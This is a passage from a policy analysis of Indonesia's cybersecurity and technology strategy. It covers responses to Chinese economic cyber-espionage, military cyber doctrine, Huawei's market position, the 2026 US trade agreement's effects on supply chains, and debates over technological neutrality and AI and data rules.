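The events of 2015 offer some support to both approaches. The Obama–Xi understanding followed public indictments and reports that Washington was preparing sanctions, which suggests that open pressure can work. But few Southeast Asian governments could threaten China with damaging sanctions. The drop in reported cases was also brief, and Priyandita and Hogeveen raise the possibility that China used the period to make its hacking harder to detect, in which case the number of reported cases fell more than the hacking itself.

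Governments in the region already use some of the intermediate steps between silence and accusation. In July 2025 Singapore linked a campaign to a group with suspected Chinese ties but did not name Beijing. The Philippines has described attacks as coming "from China" without blaming the Chinese government. Indonesia and Malaysia usually publish technical reports that trace an attack to particular infrastructure without mentioning a sponsor.

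In 2022 Priyandita proposed that governments escalate gradually, starting with a diplomatic protest, moving to frank bilateral talks and, if the theft continued, raising the matter in multilateral forums to gather support. A victim could also invoke the UN norm on the misuse of a state's territory by asking Beijing to shut down a server in China. It could do this without claiming that the Chinese government controlled the server, and a refusal would be informative.

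*Silence as strategy* warns that secrecy keeps companies and the public unaware of the threat and makes governments inclined to underestimate it. Governments can avoid most of that harm without naming China. A company defending its network needs to know how the intruders got in and what they were looking for, and BSSN could publish both. Public attribution makes more sense when several governments act together and have agreed what they will do if the hacking continues.

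### Diplomats and regional help

Even a private protest needs someone to deliver it, and BSSN and the foreign ministry now divide that work. Priyandita and Muhammad Habib have proposed an Indonesian cyber ambassador, which would help. If BSSN traced the theft of a palm-oil company's research to a foreign server, the ambassador could present the evidence to the other government, and later to the UN, with a consistent message.

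Priyandita and Habib also wanted Indonesia to promote its own vision of cyberspace more actively, and noted that Australia had widened its ambassador's job to include critical technology. Ganjar Pranowo, who had proposed such a post for Indonesia, lost the 2024 election. In December 2025 Wibisono still described Indonesia's cyber diplomacy as having two lead institutions.

An ambassador could protest only about thefts that somebody had noticed. Shives and Fatahillah recount that the hackers who locked Indonesia's national data centre in June 2024 had been inside for several days beforehand, and that the government learned of the attack from users. Victims eventually notice ransomware, but they may never discover that a thief has copied their files and left.

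ASPI and Universitas Indonesia's cyber diplomacy course addresses a different shortage, that of people who understand both the technology and the rules. Its publicly available Indonesian-language videos and handbook cover sovereignty, international law, human rights and technical standards. According to The Strategist, the organisers want engineers to see the diplomatic consequences of their designs and journalists to report incidents responsibly. The article was published at the course's launch, before there were any results. The course may produce better-informed officials, but it can do little about their superiors' fear of offending China.

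Priyandita and his co-authors recommend building on existing regional networks, which could share warnings about the methods hackers use against businesses. Asia-Pacific computer emergency teams already have a common body, APCERT, and ASEAN's defence ministers have set up a network of cyber-operations centres. They also want each government to identify its most IP-intensive industries, including start-ups and university laboratories, which tend to have weaker security than banks or power stations. The Strategist's *Economic cyber-espionage* (2025) favours such prevention because IP taken by hackers "is stolen for good".

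Their diplomatic advice has had little success. ASPI put its recommendations to G20 leaders in 2022, during Indonesia's presidency, and Priyandita and colleagues repeated them in 2023, during India's. Neither country put IP theft on the agenda, nor did Brazil, which held the presidency next. The defensive measures have better prospects because a government can warn a laboratory about hackers without taking a position on China.

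### Indonesia's cyber soldiers

In their April 2025 article, Priyandita and Christian Guntur Lebang described Indonesia's cyber soldiers as "armed without a compass". The soldiers lack doctrine, an agreed statement of what a force is for and when it may act. Shives and Fatahillah cite the article in calling this gap Indonesia's most critical problem. Without doctrine, an officer who traces an attack to a server in another country has no guidance on whether to disable the server, watch it or call the foreign ministry.

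In *Indonesia Needs Offensive Cyber Defence Posture*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Geo Dzakwan Arshali and two co-authors argue that the armed forces should be able to strike back, because passive defence lets attackers go unpunished and so invites further intrusions. They recommend that Indonesia adopt elements of the American policy of "defend forward", which means disrupting attackers abroad before they reach domestic networks. The paper accepts that such powers could lead to escalation and surveillance, and proposes approval at the highest political level and review by a parliamentary committee.

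Their evidence includes BSSN's count of 3.64 billion hostile incidents in the first half of 2025. A total that large must consist mostly of automated probes, so it is weak evidence of how many serious attacks a counter-strike could have stopped. Offence also depends on attribution. A government that is unsure who hacked it can still repair its network and warn others, but if it retaliates, it may hit an innocent country or a hospital whose computers the hackers had hijacked.

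Despite their titles, the two articles both begin with doctrine. The first reform Arshali and his co-authors propose is a public white paper setting out the missions and limits of offensive operations. Indonesia could write it before deciding whether it wanted the weapons. The military's cyber unit would still be understaffed, with only about 40 per cent of the people it is supposed to have, according to Shives and Fatahillah.

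The government's response has been modest so far. Antara's *RI shelves plan for standalone cyber military branch* reports that, after shelving the separate cyber service, the defence minister discussed personnel exchanges and joint training with Singapore. His ministry has tried to calm fears about the military's new cyber mandate. Brigadier General Frega Wenas said in RRI's *Defense Ministry : Armed Forces' Domain to Manage Cyber Defense* (2025) that its purpose was not to spy on civilians. A published doctrine could make that assurance a rule that parliament could enforce.

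New legislation may not be enough. Lebang (2026), in *Indonesia's cybersecurity needs more than a law*, argues that BSSN's weakness goes beyond a lack of authority, because existing instruments have gone unused. Several of the remedies above need no new law. BSSN could warn companies about commercial hacking now, and the foreign ministry could protest privately the next time it has good evidence.

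## Technological neutrality and digital sovereignty between the United States and China

BSSN, the agency that would warn Indonesian companies about Chinese hackers, signed a cybersecurity training agreement in 2019 with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and renewed it in 2021. Indonesian officials have mostly seen the agreement as help with a shortage of skills, though it would look like a conflict of interest in Canberra or Washington. Priyandita and several co-authors have examined why the officials see it that way, and what Indonesia risks by buying freely from both sides of the US–China rivalry.

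### Neutrality, sovereignty and localisation

Technological neutrality is the policy of not favouring or excluding a technology because of its type or country of origin. Bruni (2026) explains in *Hedging through discursive strategies* that legal scholars usually mean neutrality about type. A law that accepts any secure electronic signature is neutral in this sense. Whether to buy a Chinese base station is a question of origin, and neutrality on that question is a foreign policy. Farlina Said describes it as the right to choose the technology that best suits a need, which lets ASEAN members stay out of American schemes such as the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's campaign against Chinese suppliers.

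Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to control the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. Governments disagree about what that involves. Beijing emphasises state control over information, data storage and market access. Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, who took office in October 2024, has emphasised production. He said that year that Indonesia "must not merely be a market" and complained that Apple had only two suppliers in the country.

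Localisation means a foreign firm adapting to local needs and politics, for example by training local staff and officials. It is different from data localisation, a rule that companies must store data in the country.

Neutrality can undermine sovereignty even when a government applies it honestly. Suppose an Indonesian phone company holds an open tender every five years. A Chinese supplier wins the first on price and trains the company's engineers. At the next tender, a rival's bid has to cover retraining and new spare parts, so the Chinese supplier wins again even though the rules favour no one. The company can still choose another supplier, but switching has become expensive. Localisation adds to this effect because the engineers' skills are most useful with the equipment they trained on.

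### How Huawei won trust

In *Localization and China's Tech Success in Indonesia*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Priyandita, van der Kley and Herscovitch (2022) set out to explain why Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese company, had become trusted cybersecurity providers in Indonesia with hardly any public opposition. Indonesians trusted China far less than the United States or Japan, and some had protested against Chinese projects that brought in Chinese workers. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they interviewed officials, academics and people in the industry. They asked every interviewee whether the two companies had a poor reputation, and all said no.

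All the Indonesian interviewees called price a big factor. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that Huawei undercut competitors by around 30 per cent, helped by tens of billions of dollars in Chinese state support. Chinese state banks also offered credit to Indonesian buyers. According to a private research firm, Huawei had 31.7 per cent of Indonesia's network equipment market in 2021, and Nokia had 14.6 per cent.

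Training met a different need, for IT workers. Indonesia had 278 per million people, compared with 1,834 in Malaysia. In 2020 Huawei promised to train 100,000 Indonesians within five years, and it later claimed to have reached nearly 7,000 government officials since 2019. The authors were sceptical at first but concluded that Huawei trained thousands of Indonesians a year, and probably tens of thousands. Onno Purbo, an Indonesian IT specialist, accepted a free five-week course for his students and estimated that more than 1,000 were taking it. When the authors asked why Huawei offered the course, he replied, "Because they want us to buy their equipment." ZTE said that a centre it opened in 2006 would train 10,000 students a year, but the authors found no sign that it ever had.

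Indonesians also made up around 90 per cent of Huawei's more than 2,000 employees in the country, which spared the company the complaints about imported labour. But Priyandita and colleagues point out that Indonesians were learning to install and maintain networks while China continued to build the hardware. That kind of training does not make Indonesia the producer Prabowo wants it to be.

Officials knew about the risk of espionage but thought every foreign supplier carried some. Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed American and Australian spying on Indonesia, and in 2013 it emerged that Australia had hacked President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono's phone. "If we're constantly afraid, our development will stagnate," a senior official told the authors. They found few public cases in which Chinese equipment itself had enabled spying. They also did not find that a 2021 agreement between BSSN and China's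 internet regulator, which endorsed "state sovereignty for cyberspace", had changed how Indonesia governs the internet.

The interviews are good evidence of what officials thought, but weaker evidence of why Huawei won. Huawei offered low prices, credit and training together, so nobody can tell how many contracts it would have won on price alone. The lack of protest is also ambiguous, because few phone users know who made the nearest base station, whereas a cement plant with foreign workers is easy to see.

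In 2022, the authors expected neither the US–China rivalry nor Chinese hacking to alter Jakarta's position, and advised rich democracies to offer training and affordable equipment instead of warnings. Washington has since used access to its market as leverage. On 19 February 2026, Indonesia signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. Under Article 5.2, Indonesia is to cooperate, in accordance with its own laws, in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List, an American register of foreign firms subject to export restrictions. Huawei has been on that list since 2019, so a strict reading would cover Indonesian phone companies' orders for Huawei equipment.

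The agreement had not taken effect when DFDL, a law firm, wrote its update *US Indonesia Trade Deal* after 24 July 2026. Indonesia had yet to confirm that it had completed its domestic procedures, and its parliament wanted a thorough review. The buying pattern also seems to have continued after the Carnegie study. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Counterpoint Southeast Asia #10*, which cites a 2023 finance ministry report, says Chinese firms win most base-station projects while the United States remains the main provider of software.

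### Why "de-risking" still hurts

Dzakwan and Priyandita (2024) examine the rivalry itself in *Navigating US-China Technology Competition*, a report for the Jakarta think tank CSIS Indonesia. They consider a return to full economic integration unlikely because Donald Trump wanted further restrictions on trade with Chinese firms and an economic slowdown could make Beijing less accommodating. They also doubt that the two economies will separate completely, because that would cost both too much.

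They expect selective "de-risking" instead, in which each side cuts ties in advanced sectors that might give the other a military advantage. According to Dzakwan and Priyandita, most restrictions covered minerals, chemicals, electronics and equipment parts, but the competition was spreading to data, software and connected devices. Connected cars, for example, raise security concerns because their cameras can send pictures abroad.

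They argue that the rivalry could harm Indonesia's trade with both countries, disrupt foreign investment and expose the country to economic cyber-espionage. This can happen even if neither power targets Indonesia. For example, an investor may delay building a factory in Java because it is unclear whether its products will be legal in the United States in three years.

The rivalry also brings gains. *The China U.S. Tech War Under Trump 2.0* (2025), a commentary from Indonesia's Binus University, credits neutrality with attracting investment from both sides to Southeast Asia. Indonesia's exports of semiconductor devices and circuits rose from US$1.5 billion in 2024 to about US$4.1 billion in 2025, according to Antara News' *Managing strategic trade for Indonesia's technology value chains* (2026). Whether Indonesia has lost or gained overall is therefore uncertain, but the case for managing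 the risks holds either way.

Dzakwan and Priyandita mainly criticise Jakarta for keeping security and economic considerations apart in its technology strategies. If one ministry judges a factory by the jobs it creates and another judges a network by its price, both may choose sensibly without anyone checking whether the two projects depend on the same foreign company. Bruni's study of official statements from 2015 to 2024 found that Indonesian officials increasingly described reliance on foreign technology as a security matter, especially from 2022. This change in language does not necessarily affect how ministries buy technology.

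### The tech council and a router

In February 2025, *Indonesia needs a tech council to navigate the digital future* (Priyandita and Santoso, 2025) proposed a national body to deal with these problems. It gave three signs that the technology rivalry would last: wider American and Chinese export controls, growing economic cyber-espionage and the emergence of DeepSeek. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released an AI model that rivalled leading American ones despite US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. Its success gave American officials a reason to reconsider their controls and countries such as Indonesia a cheap Chinese alternative.

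Priyandita and Santoso expected both powers to press their partners to adopt similar restrictions. The United States did so in its 2026 trade agreement with Indonesia. Article 5.1 requires Indonesia to adopt a measure of equivalent effect when the United States restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Indonesia, provided the two have identified a shared concern. Indonesia must also align with American export controls and stop its companies from undermining them, for instance by selling China goods that American firms may not sell there.

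Their supply-chain example is Indonesian exports to the United States that contain Chinese parts. In a hypothetical case, an Indonesian factory sells a wi-fi router to an American importer for $100. Chinese parts account for $60 of the price, including $12 for a wireless module. Parts from elsewhere cost $15, and the remaining $25 pays for Indonesian work and profit. Different American rules would affect the router differently.

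| Possible American rule | What the exporter must know | Result for the router |
|---|---|---|
| Higher duties on Chinese goods sent through other countries | Where the real manufacturing happens | Safe if the factory assembles it, but not if the factory only repackages it |
| A limit of 50 per cent Chinese content | The origin and cost of every part | Fails, at 60 per cent |
| A ban on modules from a named Chinese company | Who made the module | Banned because of a $12 part |
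| Restrictions on Chinese-owned producers | Who ultimately owns the factory | Banned if a Chinese firm moved production to Indonesia |

Suppose the duty is 10 per cent on Indonesian routers and 40 per cent on Chinese ones. If American customs officers reclassify the $100 router as Chinese, the duty rises from $10 to $40. The extra $30 is more than Indonesia earns from the router.

Priyandita and Santoso worry most about ownership, warning that Washington might designate all Chinese entities as "foreign entities of concern". The United States has mostly used that label to deny subsidies and tax credits, so the designation would not close the market by itself, though a later import rule could build on it.

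They also say that Indonesia has not fully assessed how many Chinese components its technology exports to the United States contain. A manufacturer that knew about the module problem early might switch to an $18 alternative and lose $6 per router, but otherwise it might not find out until American customs stopped the shipment.

Indonesia is developing Strategic Trade Management, a system of controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which it promised in the US agreement. According to Antara News, officials will classify products, check who will use them and issue licences. The system will help establish where sensitive goods go, but it may not show where their parts came from, which the router's manufacturer does not know.

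### Coordination or another agency?

A council would join several existing and planned government bodies working on digital policy. The National Economic Council, which Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan chairs, already reports to Prabowo on the government's digital platform, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *President Prabowo Pushes Acceleration of AI-Based GovTech to Strengthen State Governance* (2026). Officials have also planned a National Cyber and AI Task Force, which VietnamPlus' *Indonesia enhances capabilities in AI and cybersecurity* describes as a way to strengthen regulation across sectors. In November 2026, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, urged Indonesia's diplomats to secure digital partnerships abroad, according to Antara News' *Indonesia seeks technology gains through digital diplomacy* (2026).

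A tech council that could only invite ministries to meetings would probably do no better than BSSN did in coordinating the response to the 2024 ransomware attack. It would need the power to demand supply-chain data and delay a major purchase until someone had assessed the risks.

Money and political attention are also scarce. The Jakarta Post's *Budget cuts undermine Indonesia's geopolitical strategy, warns study* (2026) reports that a May 2026 study blamed budget constraints for limiting Indonesia's foreign-policy institutions and stressed the president's personal influence over policy. A council would have little effect without Prabowo's backing, but it might not outlast his presidency if it relied on that backing entirely.

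Still, someone needs to map supply chains, and none of these bodies is clearly responsible for it. A small unit with legal powers inside the National Economic Council or the trade ministry could do the work without a new agency. Wider reform may also be necessary. A paper published by the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, calls for an overhaul of how Indonesia makes strategic policy.

### Is neutrality enough?

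In January 2024, Priyandita and Habib urged Indonesia to promote its vision of tech neutrality more actively. Later that year, in a passage about Indonesia's failure to manage risk, Priyandita and Dzakwan attributed the principle largely to the country's position as a consumer of technology. The two positions are compatible if neutrality is a sensible default that does not replace checks on particular suppliers.

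The default suits Indonesia as a buyer because competing suppliers lower the price and the country has few producers of its own to protect. One official interviewed for Bruni's study said Indonesia set "no product limitations based on origin" for goods that met its regulations. Business interviewees cared more about price and technical quality than about geopolitics.

Academics and civil society groups were more worried that short-term gains would leave Indonesia dependent on one country. Chatib Basri, a former Indonesian finance minister, argues more bluntly in Harvard Kennedy School's *Q&A with M. Chatib Basri on "Active Alignment"* that "neutrality without strategy is not safety, it is drift". The May 2026 study also found that Indonesia would probably struggle to stay non-aligned in an open conflict.

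Malaysia's neutrality came under pressure even without a war. In 2024 its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered the country as the "most neutral and non-aligned location" for making semiconductors. It later agreed to mirror American export controls to protect that industry, which depends heavily on American components, according to Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector*. Malaysia had declared its neutrality much more openly than Indonesia, but this did not protect it from the pressure. Jaknanihan (2026), in *Geoeconomic headwinds fracture ASEAN neutrality*, sees the same weakness across ASEAN, which outside economic pressure has proved able to divide.

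Indonesia could stay neutral about most purchases and set stricter conditions for a few critical systems. It might limit any foreign supplier's share of the core phone network and require every supplier to let inspectors examine its software. Such rules would treat Huawei, Nokia and Cisco alike.

The trade agreement would make this harder. Article 3.4 bars Indonesia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business. Government procurement is exempt, and regulators could still ask for source code in a specific investigation. An annex exempts American companies from local content requirements, which Indonesia uses to promote domestic production. If the agreement takes effect, Indonesia could apply its full inspection rule to Chinese and European suppliers but not to American ones. A limit on market share might avoid that problem.

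### AI and data rules in late 2026

AI could make Southeast Asia more dependent on outsiders than phone networks have. *As the US and China compete*, a Malaysian commentary, warns that the region may provide the land and electricity for data centres while relying on foreign chips, models and cloud services. Forbes and Maughan (2026), in *ASEAN must strike a balanced AI relationship with China*, recommend buying from several suppliers while investing in domestic capability. This would keep the advantages of neutrality and make it easier for governments to refuse a bad offer.

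Indonesia has a national AI strategy for 2020 to 2045. In *Consolidation Without Completion*, Putra describes the government's approach as flexible and risk-based, and says that presidential regulations on an AI roadmap and AI ethics were still pending at the start of 2026. Ministries are adopting AI before a full set of rules is in place. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's largest AI experiment barely has safety net* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Luhut demonstrated the facial recognition on the government's AI-powered platform and said the platform had reached 80 per cent connectivity across eight ministries and agencies.

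The rules on sending data abroad are also unsettled. Indonesia's 2022 data protection law allows a company to transfer personal data if the destination protects it at least as well as Indonesia does, if binding safeguards apply or if the person consents. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to recognise American protection as adequate, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The agreement the two countries signed in 2026 commits Indonesia to ensuring data transfers "with appropriate protection", and officials say this covers only commercial data, not state or security information. ASEAN's new digital economy agreement adds regional rules on data flows. Until the US agreement enters into force, the 2022 law governs whether an Indonesian company may store its customers' records on an American server.
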